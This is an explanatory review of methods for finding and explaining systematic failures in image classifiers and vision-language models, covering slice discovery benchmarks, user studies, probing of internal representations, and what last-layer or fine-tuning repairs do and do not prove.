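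| Method | Planted errors found, drawn pictures (80% limits) | False groups, drawn pictures | Planted errors found, photographs (50% limits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, despite the looser limits. Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because it uses CLIP, which was trained on photographs rather than drawings of squares. The team couldn't calculate a rate of false groups for the photographs because those classifiers probably had natural weaknesses as well.

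When a classifier had more planted errors, the methods found a smaller share of them. They often merged two errors into one group, which then matched neither. All the methods except Spotlight were also worse at finding errors that needed more features to define and were therefore rarer.

These two effects were hard to separate on the photographs. When the team tried to plant several errors in a classifier, the classifier was less likely to learn the rare ones, so classifiers with more errors also had errors that were more common. The team ran extra tests that varied only the number of errors or only how specific they were, and both effects remained. Domino did better than PlaneSpot when the classifier had a single, common planted error.

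Real classifiers could easily have more than three systematic errors, and a safety engineer worries most about the rare ones that nobody has noticed. The 48% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for safety work. However, planted errors come from deliberately wrong training labels, and Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether natural errors behave the same way.

### Why a group can look worse than its description

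A search for errors may return only the misclassified tenth of the pictures that fit a description, as in the earlier example of "zebras with people" from Plumb and colleagues. This selection effect arises because Domino uses the classifier's answers to form groups and PlaneSpot uses its confidence, so both tend to separate the misclassified zebras from the others. Tag-first methods avoid this because they count every image that has the tags, whether classified correctly or not. But with millions of combinations to choose from, they can still pick one whose error rate is high by chance.

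Measuring the failure rate on new images corrects this only if the method selects those images using the description alone. If it uses the classifier's answers, it will gather the errors again.

### What people conclude from the groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can turn such groups into correct statements about a classifier. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs, this time without planting any errors, and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 groups, and the team made another 20 by picking misclassified images at random.

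The participants were 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each student saw the top 20 images from each of 12 groups, without knowing which method had produced the groups, and wrote down where the network seemed to do badly. This gave 180 hypotheses, three per group, such as "broccoli on pizza".

The team then looked for up to 40 images that matched each hypothesis, using CLIP to suggest candidates and checking them by eye. They found at least 15 images for 136 hypotheses and left out the other 44. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points lower than on typical images of the same object.

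| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more planted errors than Domino in SpotCheck's photographs, but here it did no better than a coin toss and not clearly better than the random errors.

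People could not tell from the images which hypotheses were correct. Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors, and said that about 13 of the 20 images matched their description, compared with 9 for the random errors. But among the groups from these two methods, the number of matching images had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06). When at least 15 images matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all the groups. The selection effect would produce this result, since every image in a group can match the description even if the group includes only the matching images that the classifier got wrong.

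The participants also disagreed with one another. Three people saw each group of images, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. One person's description is therefore only one of several that the images might suggest.

The study may slightly overstate how well the methods work. Johnson and colleagues call their matching images a new sample, but they seem to have drawn them from the same test images that the methods had searched. Some of the errors that led to a hypothesis could therefore have helped to confirm it. The 44 hypotheses without enough matching images probably included many rare conditions, so the study provides little evidence about those. With only 15 to 40 images per hypothesis, the measured accuracy can be off by about 10 points, and some verdicts near the 20-point limit must be wrong.

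### Sentences and concepts instead of tags

Newer methods are meant to describe groups more precisely. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces tags with whole sentences, which can express relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". The method is mainly for object detectors.

A language model writes sentences about conditions that are likely to be difficult, then writes more after reading descriptions of a sample of the images. A vision-language model scores how well each sentence fits each object, from 0 to 1, based on the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". If a sentence describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score rises. The method keeps a sentence if the error rate rises with a slope of at least 0.2 in some part of the range above a score of 0.5. If that slope held from 0.5 to 1, there would be 10 more errors per 100 objects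 at the top of the range than at the bottom.

This test avoids the zebra problem because correct and incorrect objects both get scores. However, it takes the steepest slope among many small ranges, some with as few as five objects, and noise alone will often produce a steep slope in one of them. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which should be less vulnerable to noise, and got almost the same results.

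To evaluate the method, three researchers studied the errors of several detectors and defined 21 weaknesses. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of 21 more for another task. The main measure, precision at 10, takes the ten images or objects that a method places most firmly in a group and gives the fraction that belong to a known weakness. GH-ESD scored 0.73 and HiBug2 0.63. GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, of which 74% were relevant to a known weakness, whereas HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% were relevant. The language model that judged relevance, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had also written GH-ESD's sentences, so its judgments may have been biased towards its own wording.

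This benchmark can't show whether GH-ESD finds causes nobody expected. Wherever an error didn't fit one of the weaknesses they had defined, Zhang and colleagues replaced the detector's answer with the correct one. This removed exactly the errors that an expert's list had missed. They also didn't confirm the sentences on new images before counting them as weaknesses, and they concede that automatically written hypotheses may be incomplete.

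*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures in concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first predict readable concepts, such as a bird's size or wing colour, and then compute the class from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE switches each concept on or off to find which ones affect the wrong answers most. It then groups the misclassified images by the model's predictions for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most strongly determine which images belong to it.

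The team tested the method on four datasets with two known weaknesses each. In Waterbirds, for example, most training images show landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so the known weaknesses are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The table gives precision at 10 for one type of concept bottleneck model.

| Collection | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
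| CelebA (men and women) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum (adding two digits) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

These scores depend heavily on the set-up. With ordinary networks on Waterbirds, Domino scored 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' tests and 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the biased training set, where landbirds on water are rare. The measure also uses only the best-matching group for each known weakness, so returning many useless groups as well doesn't lower a method's score.

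CB-SLICE can add detail to a known weakness, such as a bird classifier's errors on landbirds shown against water. The classifier was right on about 80% of these images, so the background alone did not cause the errors. In one group of misclassified landbirds, the classifier had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds.

But CB-SLICE groups only misclassified images, so selection alone gives every group a failure rate of 100%, whatever its description. To find out whether a description marks a weakness, you would also have to count the correctly classified images that fit it. For the groups that didn't match a known weakness, Konforti and colleagues only looked at examples and didn't measure failure rates on new images.

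CB-SLICE also again requires a fixed list of concepts, with labels that cover the data well, including whatever makes the classifier fail. For Waterbirds, the concepts were 112 annotated bird features plus the background. If a bird is behind a branch and no concept covers that, CB-SLICE can only describe the error using the concepts it has.

### X-rays and military vehicles

Hospital images often come with a written report and metadata about how staff took the image, which might make hidden groups easier to find. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (February 2026) extends Domino to use all three. The method embeds the X-ray, report and metadata with a medical version of CLIP, then groups the combined embeddings. To describe a group, the method looks for words that are more common in the reports and metadata of misclassified cases than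 in those of correctly classified cases with the same diagnosis.

The experiments planted three kinds of failure. A classifier for collapsed lungs learned a false link with medical devices, a classifier for enlarged hearts saw very few side views of diseased patients, and a third classifier learned from frontal views with 30% of the positive labels flipped. Each result is an average over 100 repetitions with 1,000 training images and 300 test images.

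| Information used | False link with devices | Rare side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, without grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Metadata only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

(The first row is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute, and the others give precision at 10.)

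Metadata helped most with the side views, but it already records the view, so comparing failure rates for front and side views would have revealed the same weakness. For the wrong labels, grouping by image was no better than looking at all the errors together, and with metadata alone more than half of the repetitions produced no usable group. Adding more information didn't always help. Each repetition produced up to five groups, and the experiment counted only the one that best matched the planted failure. A hospital wouldn't know which group that was, so the scores are somewhat optimistic.

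The words were often apt. "Tube" and "line" referred to the devices, and "lateral" to the side views. The word for the wrong labels was "portable", which makes sense only to someone who knows that portable machines usually take frontal views. The framework checks how well each word fits the images in the group, but it doesn't measure the failure rate on new X-rays that match the word.

Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried a similar method at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to see whether it could speed up testing of military systems. The method subtracts the average embedding of each class, so that the groups reflect the surroundings more than the object. GPT-5 mini then uses five terms to describe what ten images from each group have in common.

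The team began with a dog-breed classifier that was right on 90% of 887 test photographs. The method formed nine groups, such as puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture, but left 469 photographs (53%) ungrouped. Based on the published accuracies, these contained about 42 of the classifier's roughly 84 errors, so the method gave no description for about half of the errors.

Only one group looked weak, with an accuracy of 71% (four of its 14 photographs were misclassified). GPT-5 mini described the photographs as blurred or low in resolution, with cluttered backgrounds, which could plausibly cause errors. But the low accuracy could also be chance. If the classifier were right on 90% of such photographs, it would still get at least four of 14 wrong about 4% of the time. With nine groups of that size, at least one would do this badly about a third of the time.

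Alblas and colleagues checked most of the descriptions by hand and found that the leading terms fitted 79–100% of the photographs in the groups described. They did not test the descriptions on new images, so this check does not show that the classifier has a general weakness on, for example, blurred photographs.

Every test photograph was also damaged in one of five ways, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method sorted these photographs into three groups: one with artificial rain and snow, one with black bars, and one with both motion-blurred and partly blacked-out pictures. It detected even mild damage, but it merged two causes in the last group, and the description of that group wrongly included "indoor".

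The military images were harder. One set had 289 pictures of vehicles cut from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and the method mostly grouped them by video. One video was of poor quality, and the classifier was right on only 45% of its pictures. The method put most of these pictures in their own group, where the classifier's accuracy was 44%. But it described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which doesn't mention the poor quality and would fit almost any photograph. When the team added two more military collections, most of the 22 groups contained pictures from only one collection, so grouping by file name would have given nearly the same result.

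Part of the problem is that GPT-5 mini was given only the pictures in the group, so it could not tell what set them apart. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had proposed comparing each difficult group with the most similar easy group and keeping only sentences that fit the difficult one better. It had also proposed checking each sentence against all the images that match it, including those the model handles well, which avoids the selection effect. This method might have revealed the poor picture quality of the Ukrainian videos, but it chooses from sentences written in advance, so one of them would have to mention picture quality.

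## What the explanations reveal about the classifier and its repair

Even an accurate description of a weak group, such as "dogs in snow", does not show how the network gets from the pixels to the wrong answer, because two classifiers can work quite differently and still have the same failure rate in every subgroup. Le Coz and colleagues nevertheless concluded that their attributes give insight into how the dog classifier decides.

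### Two classifiers with the same failure rates

Suppose two networks label pictures "dog" or "not dog". Each computes a feature d, which is 1 if it detects a dog and 0 if not, and a feature s, which is 1 if there is snow. The last layer combines the features into a score, and the network labels the picture "dog" if the score is positive.

In the blind classifier, the score is 2d − 1, but d stays at 0 whenever the dog is in snow. In the overruled classifier, d is always correct, but the score is 2d − 2s − 1, so snow lowers the score for "dog". The classifier could have learned this from training pictures in which dogs rarely appeared in snow.

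| Picture | Blind classifier | Overruled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 2 − 1 = 1, "dog" | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, "dog" |
| Dog in snow | 0 − 1 = −1, "not dog" | 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, "not dog" |
| Grass without a dog | 0 − 1 = −1, "not dog" | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, "not dog" |
| Snow without a dog | 0 − 1 = −1, "not dog" | 0 − 2 − 1 = −3, "not dog" |

Both classifiers fail on every dog in snow and on nothing else, so a table of failure rates can't distinguish them, however many attributes it includes. Replacing the snow with grass would correct both classifiers' predictions, so this intervention wouldn't distinguish them either.

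The two classifiers need different repairs, though. Setting the weight for snow to zero corrects all of the overruled classifier's errors. Changing the last layer can't help the blind classifier, because a dog in snow produces the same value of d as a picture without a dog, and snow isn't evidence of a dog. Its earlier layers have to learn to detect dogs in snow.

### Networks of both kinds

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, produced something close to this pair. They trained networks to recognise the bottom half of a picture, which showed a digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 that always matched the correct answer in training. When the two halves disagreed in testing, accuracy on the worst combination was 0% for all three kinds of picture.

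The team then fitted a new last layer on pictures without the misleading link and left the features unchanged. Accuracy became high for digits and clothing, so those features already contained the right information. Accuracy did not become high for cars and trucks. If even 1% of the training pictures broke the link, the team could also classify cars and trucks accurately from the features.

The same repair worked on Waterbirds, where about 95% of the training images show a bird against its usual background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. At least 18 percentage points of the original 25.1% failure rate therefore came from how the last layer weighted features the network already had.

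That network was pretrained on ImageNet, which may be where its bird features came from. *Freeze then Train* (2022) also describes conditions in which retraining the last layer isn't enough. Ordinary training learns the right features well only if they predict the label with much less noise than the misleading features do. Otherwise, training can leave the network with worse features than it started with.

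### Evidence that is present but unused

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimate how often each kind of failure occurs, though in models that answer questions about images rather than in plain classifiers. They asked two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph. If a model answered "green" for a red traffic light, they wanted to know whether its internal representation of the image contained the correct colour.

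They tested this with a probe, a small model that reads the larger model's internal numbers:

1. The larger model holds a list of numbers for each patch of the image at each layer. The team fed these numbers into its output layer, which normally chooses the next word, to get a ranking of all the words it knows.
2. For each patch of the traffic light, they calculated the fraction of competing colour words that ranked below "red", and averaged this over the patches.
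3. A logistic regression, trained on objects with annotated colours, combined the averages from all the layers into a verdict on whether the evidence for red was present.

A separate probe tested whether the model had located the object, and the team counted the evidence as present only if both probes were positive. Together the probes had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. Both were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

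The probes make mistakes, so the team also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present. The remaining 1 − μ should produce mostly negative results, which gives

share of negative results ≥ (1 − μ) × (rate of negative results when the evidence is absent)

Nobody can measure the last rate directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The team instead added enough noise to each object to weaken the evidence without hiding the answer from a person, and used the rate of negative results on those images. For LLaVA, the published figures imply a rate of about 69%. The original images gave 15.6% negative results, so

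μ ≥ 1 − 0.156 / 0.693 ≈ 0.775

The same calculation gives 61.0% for Qwen. (The team also derived an upper bound by blurring everything except the object, but it is less informative.)

The lower bound assumes that the probes give a negative result at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise has weakened it, which is plausible but untestable. If the true rate for absent evidence were only 50%, the bounds would fall to 69% for LLaVA and 40% for Qwen, and we could no longer be sure that most of Qwen's errors are of this kind.

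"Present" is also a weak condition. If "red" outranks nine of the ten other colours, it scores 0.9, even if the colour above it is the "green" that the model predicted. Some of the errors may not be real errors, because the team merged the annotations into short lists of options. For example, beige counts as white, and an octagonal sign counts as triangular.

Veikherman and colleagues provide better evidence by intervening inside the models. They increased the attention that each model's text part gives to the object's patches. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the other errors, but made about 5% of previously correct answers wrong. The difference in correction rates suggests that the probes measure something real, although about three quarters of the errors in the first group remained.

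We can't apply these percentages to plain classifiers, because a question-answering model can lose information when it connects a question to the right part of the image, a step that plain classifiers don't have.

### Linking attributes to the features

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) tried to determine whether each error of a plain classifier arose in its last layer or earlier. The classifier, a ResNet18, sorted photographs into ten classes, such as trucks, ships and frogs. The researchers fitted a linear map from its features to CLIP's embeddings and used CLIP to classify the mapped features. If this classification was correct, they attributed the error to the last layer, and otherwise to the earlier layers. Of 145 errors on photographs that CLIP could classify correctly by itself, they attributed 84 to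 the last layer and 61 to the earlier ones.

The researchers tested the method by deliberately damaging the network. When they randomised some weights throughout the earlier layers, the method attributed 91% of the errors to those layers, and when they damaged the last layer, it attributed 98% to that layer. But when they damaged only one block of the earlier layers, it attributed 72% of the errors to the last layer, which was intact. The split between 84 and 61 is therefore only a rough guide.

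The map also makes the features readable by letting CLIP compare them with words such as "wheels" and "tail". For misclassified trucks with a fault in the earlier layers, the results of several comparisons involving wheels or text differed by 25–45 percentage points from those for correctly classified trucks. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network has trouble with wheels and text. However, there were only eight such misclassified trucks, so a difference of 25 percentage points corresponds to just two photographs.

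A method that explains one error at a time comes from Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. For each of about 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes or blur, they find the direction in which the classifier's features change when the concept is present. For a misclassified image, they then look for a small set of weights w that makes the last layer give the right answer when it receives

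features + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept directions. The method can't add a concept that the features already contain or remove one they lack. If "dog" and "snow" were on the list, it would tell our two classifiers apart: it would add "dog" for the blind one and remove "snow" for the overruled one.

Abid and colleagues tested this on 20 networks, each trained on images in which one kind of animal always appeared with the same object or setting. A network that had seen dogs only in snow, for example, misclassified dogs without snow. The method listed the planted concept, here snow, among its top three for 95% of such errors, compared with 4% for a network trained without the link. When the planted concept was not among those the method could choose from, it listed similar concepts or ones that tend to occur with it, so its explanations can also be misleading when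 the real cause is not an available concept.

Even with a good list of attributes, a change that corrects an answer doesn't necessarily identify what caused the error. *CoLa-DCE* (2024) describes a brambling that a classifier mislabelled as a junco, another small bird. Adding an orange chest, a blue-grey head and slightly different feathers corrected the answer, and the paper calls such missing features the root cause. But a different set of changes might also have corrected it.

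Attributes predicted from a classifier's features can also just describe the wrong class it chose. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019), Gulshad, Akata and colleagues altered bird photographs very slightly to fool a classifier, then predicted each bird's attributes from the classifier's features. When a painted bunting, which has a red belly and a blue head, was misclassified as a herring gull, the predicted attributes changed to a white belly and a white head. A second network often couldn't find the new attributes in the altered photographs.

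The team trained the attribute predictor to reproduce each species' attribute list, so features that resemble a gull's will produce a gull's attributes whatever caused the resemblance. This weakens the team's use of the predicted attributes to explain the error. The accuracy figures are more informative. Small alterations to the bird photographs cut the classifier's accuracy from 81% to 31%, while the accuracy of a classifier that used the predicted attributes fell only from 77% to 57%. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the features were still enough to identify the species, although the original classifier got it wrong. This may not hold for errors caused by fog or an unusual viewpoint.

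Concept bottleneck models make the distinction easier to see, because they compute the answer from readable concepts. Konforti and colleagues found both kinds of failure in a model that adds two handwritten digits. In one group of errors, the model misread a 3 as a 2 and gave 5 instead of 6. In another, it read two 1s correctly but got the sum wrong, because 90% of such pairs in the training data were red and these were not. Adding more varied 3s to the training data should help with the first problem, and adding more uncoloured pairs of 1s should help with the second. In a model like this, attributes reveal part of the decision process, but not how the model gets from pixels to concepts.

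### What a successful repair proves

If engineers add pictures of dogs in snow to the training data and the errors disappear, then the errors were avoidable and the new pictures supplied something the network had lacked. But the improvement doesn't show what was missing. The network may have failed to detect dogs in snow, or it may have detected them but given more weight to the snow, and retraining the whole network could fix either problem.

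On standard tests, training that concentrates on the subgroup with the worst results seems to change mainly how much weight a network gives each feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared this method with ordinary training. The method did much better, but ordinary networks did about as well once they had a new last layer. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that misleading features stay in a network even after it has learned the right ones well.

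A repair can also lower overall accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer for Waterbirds, overall accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, weighting each combination of bird and background by its frequency in training. The failure rate on that mix therefore roughly tripled. For hair colour in CelebA, accuracy on the worst subgroup rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while overall accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The background and the person's sex had usually been useful clues. The unrepaired network is therefore the better choice if nearly all the birds it will classify appear against their usual background.

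Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, studied such side effects in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. They gave it pairs of yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, such as whether a car is above or below a skateboard, and trained it on pairs it got wrong. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right.

| Test | Before training | After training |
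|---|---|---|
| Failures kept out of the training data | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| New pairs, whether or not the model had failed on them | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| – spatial relations | 66.7% | 96.8% |
| – negated questions | 88.7% | 79.7% |
| Photographs of one object under another | 84.5% | 26.4% |
| Matching captions to two images | 74.3% | 49.6% |

The first row makes the repair look far better than it was. A program that read the questions but not the images got 73.2% of the same pairs right, because the failures had patterns in their wording. The row also doesn't show that accuracy on negated questions about absent objects, which were rare in the training data, fell from 88.0% to 65.9%.

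Training on the model's own failures did improve accuracy on new pairs, to 92.4%. But training on pairs that the team chose without regard to whether the model had failed raised it to 92.0%, too close to tell apart, so the improvement doesn't show that the failures were the right thing to train on. Accuracy on two-image questions fell because of general training material that the team had mixed in to preserve other abilities, not because of the repair itself. That material alone lowered accuracy to 48.4%.

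The model also failed to use information it had about the photographs of one object under another. After training, it still chose the right caption for every photograph. Its answers to direct questions correctly placed the object under the other, but in 70% of cases they also placed it on top.

Wrong labels can also undermine training on failures. Qi and Wang checked 100 of their collected failures and found that 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. A model trained on failures without filtering out such cases had 80.8% accuracy on new pairs, lower than the model not trained on failures.

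To test an explanation by repairing the classifier, engineers need to evaluate the repaired network on new images, both of the named subgroup and of everything else. They also need to compare it with a second network trained on the same number of images chosen without the explanation. If the second network improves just as much, the repair is not evidence for the explanation.

### When a table of failure rates is enough

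Several practical decisions don't depend on the mechanism behind the failures. Suppose 5% of the pictures a classifier receives show snow, and it fails on 40% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall failure rate is 6.75%, and snow pictures account for about 30% of the failures. If a person handles all the snow pictures, the classifier's failure rate on the rest is 5%. A warning that the classifier gets 40% of snow pictures wrong is true whether the classifier is blind or overruled.

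A table can also guide data collection. The chest X-ray network that Abid and colleagues examined was trained only on frontal views, and their method attributed all 150 side-view errors they checked to the side view. As in the tests with planted side-view failures, comparing failure rates by view could have been enough to find the problem. New images should vary as much as the real ones do, so that they include causes of failure nobody has recorded.

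The table isn't enough to choose between repairs, but engineers can try the quicker one first as a test. They retrain only the last layer, which took Kirichenko and colleagues minutes on one graphics processor, even for a network trained on ImageNet. If that removes the errors on new pictures of dogs in snow without losing too much accuracy on other pictures, the features were good enough. If it doesn't, the earlier layers probably need retraining, which takes more pictures and computing time.

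Knowing the mechanism also helps predict errors in conditions the table doesn't cover. If the blind classifier misses dogs in snow because pale fur doesn't stand out against a pale background, it will probably miss them on white sand too, and a rule against using it in snow won't prevent those errors.
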